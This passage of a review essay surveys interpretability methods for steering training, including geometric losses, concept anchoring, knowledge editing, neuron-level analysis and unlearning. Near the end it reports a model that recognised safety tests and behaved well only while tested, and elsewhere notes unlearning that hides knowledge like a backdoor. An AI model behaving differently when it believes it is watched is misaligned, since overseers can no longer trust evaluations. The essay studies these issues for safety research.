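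The location and the assignment of values both mattered. Training towards the same circles in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and putting the values in each other's positions lowered it to 10.2%. Simpler targets in sensible places still helped considerably. Spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, and enlarging the model's own imperfect arrangement gave 61.9%. The period-2 target alone, which distinguishes only odd from even, gave 63.0%. Such a crude target probably couldn't do this unless training changed more than the target specified.

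Training without answers still requires labels. The loss uses the month number and offset for every question, which are enough to work out the answer. The researchers chose tasks like this to compare the two kinds of training. They expect the method to be more useful where good outputs are hard to specify, such as in models of biological data, but they haven't tested it there.

### Line breaking

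The other task was to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Llama represents the character count along a curve resembling the one Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The target for a count v was a point on a helix:

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

The researchers trained on line widths up to 150 characters and tested on widths up to 300. The model's first predicted line break missed the right place by an average of 13.5 characters before training, 4.6 after ordinary LoRA and 7.3 after geometric training. Most of the gap between the two methods came from texts with only a few earlier lines to learn the width from. With five or more earlier lines, the gap was about 0.4 characters.

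The helix itself explains less of the improvement here than the circles do for months. Training a probe's output to equal the character count, with no helix, gave an error of 7.9. Even a helix in three random dimensions reduced the error to 10.6, nearly half of the full improvement. Ordinary LoRA did best, although it raised the fit to an ideal helix only from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after geometric training.

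Geometric training on this task also lowered the model's score on MMLU from 65.4% to 62.5% and on school mathematics from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary LoRA left both scores almost unchanged, as did both methods on the months task.

### Why copying the shape back doesn't work

The researchers used activation patching to test whether geometric training works by tidying the circles. If it does, copying the tidy circles into the original model should correct its answers. For each month question, they replaced the original model's coordinates in the eight planes with the trained model's coordinates and left the rest of the activation alone. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than with random planes. Patching in the circles from the ordinary LoRA did no better.

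They then subtracted the original model's layer 18 activations from the trained model's and found the directions along which the two differed most. Patching the top 16 of these directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, raised accuracy to 68.9%, close to the trained model's 73.3%. Patching only the top direction gave 49.2%.

To find out what the 16 directions encode, the researchers replaced each question's component along them with an average over questions that shared a property. Averaging over questions with the same sum gave 60.5%. Averaging over questions with the same offset gave 22.2%, and over those with the same input month 20.7%, both worse than the original model. The directions therefore seem to mainly encode the sum, which the loss had never measured.

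This implies that the circles were useful as a training signal, but the improvement came from something else that changed with them. To move the month and the offset into place in layer 18, training had to change layer 4, which also changed the input to the layers in between. The model then had a clearer representation of the sum, which the later layers could use to answer. The model may already have done most of the addition by layer 18, in which case correcting the two inputs there would be too late. This is a plausible reading of the patching results, but they don't show how the change in layer 4 improved the representation of the sum.

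The success with 16 directions is also limited evidence that understanding geometry gives control over training. The researchers found the directions by comparing the original model with one that training had already fixed, using the same questions they tested on. Nobody could have picked the directions from the geometric account beforehand.

Line breaking gave a similar result for the target shape, but the improvement was spread across many more directions. Copying the trained helix into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Patching the 16 directions that had changed most in layer 5 increased the error to 16.1, and recovering about 68% of the improvement took 1,024 directions.

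### Training for parallel structure

A geometric loss can constrain the differences between activations without specifying their positions. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) trained models only to make certain differences parallel, then tested them on a game with a hidden rule.

In each round, the model sees one of four nonsense words and chooses left or right. The prompt then adds the correct answer and its reward, $25 or $5. After 15 to 32 rounds, the correct answers for all four words swap without warning. A player who has understood the game can infer from one mistake that all the answers have swapped, and can then answer correctly for the other three words before seeing them under the new rule. Someone who had memorised each word separately would have to relearn them one by one.

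Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after each mistake. Only 16.2% of usable sessions met this standard.

Their loss sorts the activations in a session into eight groups by the rule in force, the right answer and the reward. For each of the four combinations of answer and reward, subtracting the average activation under one rule from the average under the other gives a vector for the change of rule. The loss penalises the angles between these four vectors, measured by cosine distance (one minus the cosine), and does the same for changes of answer and of reward. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, so their distance is 0.29. The distance between (2, 0) and (3, 0) is zero because they point in the same direction.

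The reasoning is that if changing the rule always moves an activation in the same direction, later layers can respond to the change the same way for every word. The table compares training on this loss alone with ordinary training on transcripts of the game.

| Training | Sessions showing inference | Accuracy on the first new word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Parallel structure only | 43.2% | 63% |
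| Ordinary training on transcripts | 76.1% | 77% |

Applying the loss to the lowest third of the layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which was not significant, while applying it to the middle and upper thirds raised accuracy by 17 and 21 points. Zeng and Wang had also found the clearest representation of the rule in the upper layers, in sessions that showed inference, so the geometry was a reasonable guide to where to train.

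The result is weaker evidence for parallel structure than it first appears, because the loss uses the true rule and the right answer in every round, so information about the answers still enters training through the activations. The main experiments don't include a version with shuffled labels, which would show how much of the result depends on the structure. Ordinary training also produced much more inference, and it made the rule directions more parallel, raising their score from 0.48 to 0.64 with no term in the loss for parallelism.

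### Concept whitening and gradient routing

All these experiments start from a structure that researchers had already found in trained models. Researchers could instead decide before training starts where a concept should go. This might avoid the problem in BLOCK-EM, where misalignment returned through features that the search had not selected.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) is an early example for image classifiers. It replaces a standard rescaling step with whitening, which makes the entries of the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so the method can use the rotation that best aligns the axes with chosen concepts.

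Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead control which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, they replace an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is a whatever m is. If m is 0, however, the weights that produced a learn nothing from that example through this path.

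Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and let the gradients for predicting the word "California" pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well as California. Adding a single number to that entry made the model write about California.

The same technique can prepare a capability for removal. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, directing what it learned from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest and tree stories had labels, this worked better than retraining without the labelled ones, evidently because related knowledge from the unlabelled stories had gathered in the same neurons.

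### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Sparse Concept Anchoring includes a concept's chosen location in the training loss. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on very small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a colour, given by its red, green and blue values. The network compressed it to a vector z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. The aim was to place red at v = (1, 0, 0, 0), or the equivalent in five dimensions.

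Besides the reconstruction error, the loss contains two main terms:

separation = average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours

anchor = 1 − z · v, for colours labelled red

The large exponent means the separation term acts only on near neighbours. Two colours with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9 contribute 0.00003. The anchor term is zero when a labelled colour is at v and 0.5 when it is 60 degrees away.

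Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples were labelled "red". The labelling was deliberately unreliable, with pure red labelled 8% of the time and similar colours less often. But the samples were repeated draws from just 512 colours, and the result is weak evidence of how many labels an abstract concept in a language model would need.

Once red's location is known, there are two ways to act on it. The first, suppression, removes the component along v while the model runs. If the model then outputs mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for pure red, the mean squared error should be 0.25. The measured error was 0.28, and lime, purple and cyan were unaffected.

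Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write and read the first entry. With the anchor alone, deletion damaged cyan as well as red, raising the error to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the model had apparently placed it at the other end of the same axis. Suppression had spared cyan because it acts only on activations that point towards the anchor.

Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding two terms that push every colour off the axis, max(0, z · v) and z₁², where z₁ is the first entry of z. These terms are strong early in training to clear the axis, then weaken so that the anchor can pull red into the empty space. After this training, deletion raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan unchanged. They had to tune the timing by hand, and no fixed set of strengths worked well.

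These figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. The researchers measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it. The average R² was 0.95 for suppression, with little variation, but 0.86 for deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A developer who trained only one model could therefore get a noticeably worse result.

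*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, claims too much when it presents as a major advantage that bounds on the side effects come from the geometry instead of tests afterwards. The predicted error of 0.25 for suppression assumes that the model outputs grey, and the predicted error of one third for deletion assumes a random colour. Both measured errors were slightly higher, so the predictions are good estimates but not bounds. They also concern the damage to red, while the side effect that mattered was the unexpected damage to cyan.

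The summary also addresses the worry that training on internal representations teaches a model to hide them. Anchoring doesn't penalise a model for representing red, only for representing it anywhere other than its assigned place on the reserved axis. The model therefore has less reason to find another way to represent the concept than it did under BLOCK-EM's penalty on misaligned features. The distinction is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because a model trained to reconstruct colours gains nothing by hiding one.

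Fraser has since moved to a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", and he reports his progress on a Manifund funding page, *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*. Labels now apply to a whole equation, without marking which word is red. The method still moved red to the chosen direction and left accuracy essentially unchanged, but the other colours moved with it until he restored a repulsion term. He had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in these models.

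That test will be harder than the one with autoencoders, because attention can bring in information about a concept from other tokens, and residual connections may let it bypass the anchored location. Fraser and Wielopolski also warn that deletion may leave traces that help someone recover the concept. They deleted red from trained models and didn't train those models further, so it is unknown how quickly red would return.

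## Whether a geometric description identifies what to change

Sparse Concept Anchoring assigns a concept its location before training. Most other methods in the preceding sections locate a concept in a trained model and intervene there. They assume that the best place to change something is where the model represents it. This assumption failed when researchers tested it on factual knowledge.

### Locating a fact and editing it

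Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that estimates where a model stores a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which their model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at one token. If the probability rises to 0.462, those layers have recovered half of what the noise destroyed:

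(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

Other researchers had used averages of this score to choose the layer for ROME, a method that replaces one fact by editing a single MLP weight matrix. Hase and colleagues checked whether the score predicted how well edits to individual facts would work. They used ROME at nine layers to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew with a false one, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer.

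At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the high scores also count against the original assumption, because an edit that works at nearly every layer doesn't depend on finding where the model stores the fact. The result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

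One possible reply is that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing finds activations that restore a correct answer to a noisy prompt, while ROME has to produce a false answer to a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, including one in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing results somewhat predicted success on this task, but ignoring them and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

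The tracing score may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other, where edits worked across a much broader range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with higher tracing scores. These comparisons seem to be about which layers work best on average, so they don't contradict the finding about individual facts. Tracing can sometimes point to a good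 region of the model, but a developer would still have to try the edits to confirm it.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

When editing a location changes the model's behaviour as expected, researchers often take this as evidence that the concept is there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where this evidence looked very strong but was misleading.

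They repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the best probes. Steering these heads with a difference of means made the model more truthful. Steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seems to confirm that the probes had identified the right heads.

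Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference of means with an edit trained on pairs of truthful and false answers. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) W b

to the residual stream. Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is the fixed matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, and a and b are learned. The entries of b are zero except at the chosen heads. The vector b plays the role of the steering vector, and a · o sets its strength for each input.

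Training the edit at only the 16 candidate heads worked about as well as training it with no restriction on the heads. But training it at the 16 random heads, which had seemed useless before, often worked equally well. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five matched the full result, and none of those five had a probe with high accuracy.

The restriction applies only to b, not to a, so the edit can write only through the chosen heads, but its strength can depend on every head in the layer, possibly including some that the probes had picked. Still, the experiment shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a concept is represented. The random heads had looked irrelevant only because the difference of means was a weak edit for them.

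Having many places to intervene makes it easier to steer a model but harder to block a behaviour, because training may still produce the behaviour through the places left open. This seems to have happened when misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM. Llama's month arithmetic showed a related problem. Training on its number circles helped, but copying the improved circles into the original model did not.

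### Neurons as an alternative to learned directions

A single location can also have several plausible descriptions. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) builds features from groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and these features steered models better than SAE features or differences of means did. Features with similar descriptions can also have different effects. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, such as several that seemed to be about blue. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They chose these groups to be difficult, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

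In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued for returning to individual neurons, the units inside each MLP. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. If the output vector is (0.8, 0.6), a value of 2 adds (1.6, 1.2) and a value of −1 adds (−0.8, −0.6). A neuron acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Researchers don't have to train an SAE or label examples to find it.

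Interpretability researchers had largely moved away from studying individual neurons because many seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition was one explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data.

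Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when each neuron's positive and negative values are counted separately. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which should be easy to rule out. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations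 with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in the test.

Some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs but have a single effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so being able to interpret the neurons doesn't identify a single place to edit the fact.

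In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tried using neurons for safety work. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the texts that activate them and the words they promote. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

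This is impressive for a method that needs no training. But if neurons and trained vectors steer a model about equally well, we can't use steering to decide which describes it better. The tests also don't show whether someone could use neurons to choose what a model learns, because they cover only steering, detection and auditing.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the Goodfire results because neurons may be easy to describe on familiar text but much harder to describe on other inputs. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, nonsense, and prompts that contain a new pattern the model has to learn. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

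Readable neurons don't prevent the interference described earlier either, because the output vectors of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 neurons share only 4,096 dimensions.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge by training it further, a process called unlearning. They usually judge success by whether the model does worse on questions about the topic. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of several publicly available unlearned models with those of the originals, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger a special response.

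In this case, looking inside the models revealed knowledge that a test of their answers could easily miss. The finding gives developers a reason to doubt that a low score will stay low after further training, but it doesn't provide a way to remove the knowledge.

Some unlearning methods update only the weights that seem to hold the target knowledge. They rely on the same inference that failed for editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) caution that the benefit is uncertain because earlier evaluations had not rigorously examined the trade-off between removing the target knowledge and preserving the rest.

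### Dependence on how the model was trained

Many interpretability experiments use a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some unusual behaviour. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can check whether a method finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easy it is to find.

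They built 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and one of three harmless quirks. Some stated false facts about baking cakes, some favored Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the topic was military. They trained each quirk in seven ways. Six methods fine-tuned a finished model on one of three kinds of data (example answers, documents that mention the quirk indirectly, or preference pairs), either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh put the quirk into the preference data from OLMo 2's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise by accident.

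A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the training until the versions showed it at similar rates. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the version with the integrated preference data. The team also checked that a language model reading ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk, and excluded one group of models where it often could.

They then tried four interpretability methods. In one, they averaged the difference between the quirky model's activations and the original model's, then steered the quirky model with this average as it answered unrelated prompts. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk read the answers and guessed what it was. Another method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the other two, they looked for words related to the quirk in the activations.

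Each of these methods worked much better on some models than on others, even though the models behaved almost identically. The integrated models were often harder to interpret than the others. The team trained another 96 models on answers written by models that already showed the quirk, and most of these were much harder still. No other pattern held consistently across quirks, methods and model types, so a developer couldn't use these results to predict how hard a particular model will be to interpret.

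This is a serious concern for several earlier results. CAFT, BLOCK-EM and the steering vectors for emergent misalignment all relied on models that had just been fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, where the unwanted change may be unusually easy to find. The traits that Bhalla and colleagues planted before testing reward shaping may be easy to find for the same reason. A trait that a model acquired gradually, among billions of unrelated examples, might not leave such a clear direction. Szablewski and colleagues studied only small models and harmless quirks, and they tested whether methods could find a quirk, not whether they could remove it. But a trait that is harder to find is probably also harder to remove by acting on its direction.

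### Tracking a concept through training

Capsule Lens follows a concept's geometry during training without trying to change it. At each stage, it fits a simple region, called a capsule, to the activations for the concept. The capsule has a central direction, a maximum angle from that direction, and a minimum and maximum length.

Suppose two activations for a concept are (3, 4) and (8, 6). Scaled to length 1, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the central direction is (0.71, 0.71). Both activations have a cosine of 0.99 with that direction, and their lengths are 5 and 10. The capsule therefore contains every activation with a length from 5 to 10 and a cosine of at least 0.99. If the central direction turns or the region narrows later in training, these values change.

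Tang and colleagues fitted capsules to 50 examples of each concept and tested them on 50 others. On average, 94.3% of the new examples fell inside. A large enough region would contain nearly everything, so a capsule identifies a concept only if it also excludes examples without that concept. In the vision part of Qwen2-VL-2B, the capsules contained 94.6% of new images with the concept, but the reported separation score implies that they also contained about 93% of images without it. Capsules for particular words in text were much more selective.

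The capsules changed throughout the network when the image-and-text model CLIP was trained from scratch. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left them mostly unchanged, but a few concepts became more concentrated in particular layers. Those layers could be useful places to look for what the training taught, but intervening on them would first require a causal test like the one in BLOCK-EM. For most image concepts, a loss that moved the capsule would also affect nearly all other images.

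### What the laboratories have concluded

Two large AI companies, which can test interpretability methods on their own models, have moved away from trying to explain those models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's disappointment with progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries simple methods such as prompting and steering first, and measures progress by results on a concrete task.

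SAEs were part of the reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and later felt that this work had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, steering vectors and linear probes do better.

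Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better. The edit didn't require a detailed account of the model. However, the researchers used it to correct an evaluation, and the model learned nothing from it.

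*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this change, arguing that if researchers judge interpretability by how well it beats simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever improves that metric, even if it explains little. This is a reasonable worry about the field as a whole, but the comparison with simpler methods is still the one that matters to a developer deciding how to train a model.

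A year later, Anthropic announced a similar change for its interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. It now prioritises work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less.

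Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This is the clearest practical use of interpretability at a large developer, but monitoring is easier than changing how a model trains. A monitor only has to detect problems often enough to be useful, which doesn't require knowing which weights to change. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, but Lindsey lists this as a need that interpretability should help to meet. According to the update, alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

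Goodfire is much more optimistic, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability tools. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from Goodfire, promises to put "reliable controls back in the hands of AI developers". The company also produced several of the more positive results discussed here, including the audit of preference data and part of the work on neurons. Its commercial interest is no reason to dismiss these results, and Anthropic's researchers reached similar conclusions about neurons. But that interest makes the lack of simple baselines in the preference-data audit matter more.

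According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks show that a leading developer thinks the research might be valuable, but they aren't evidence that the research can control what a model learns.
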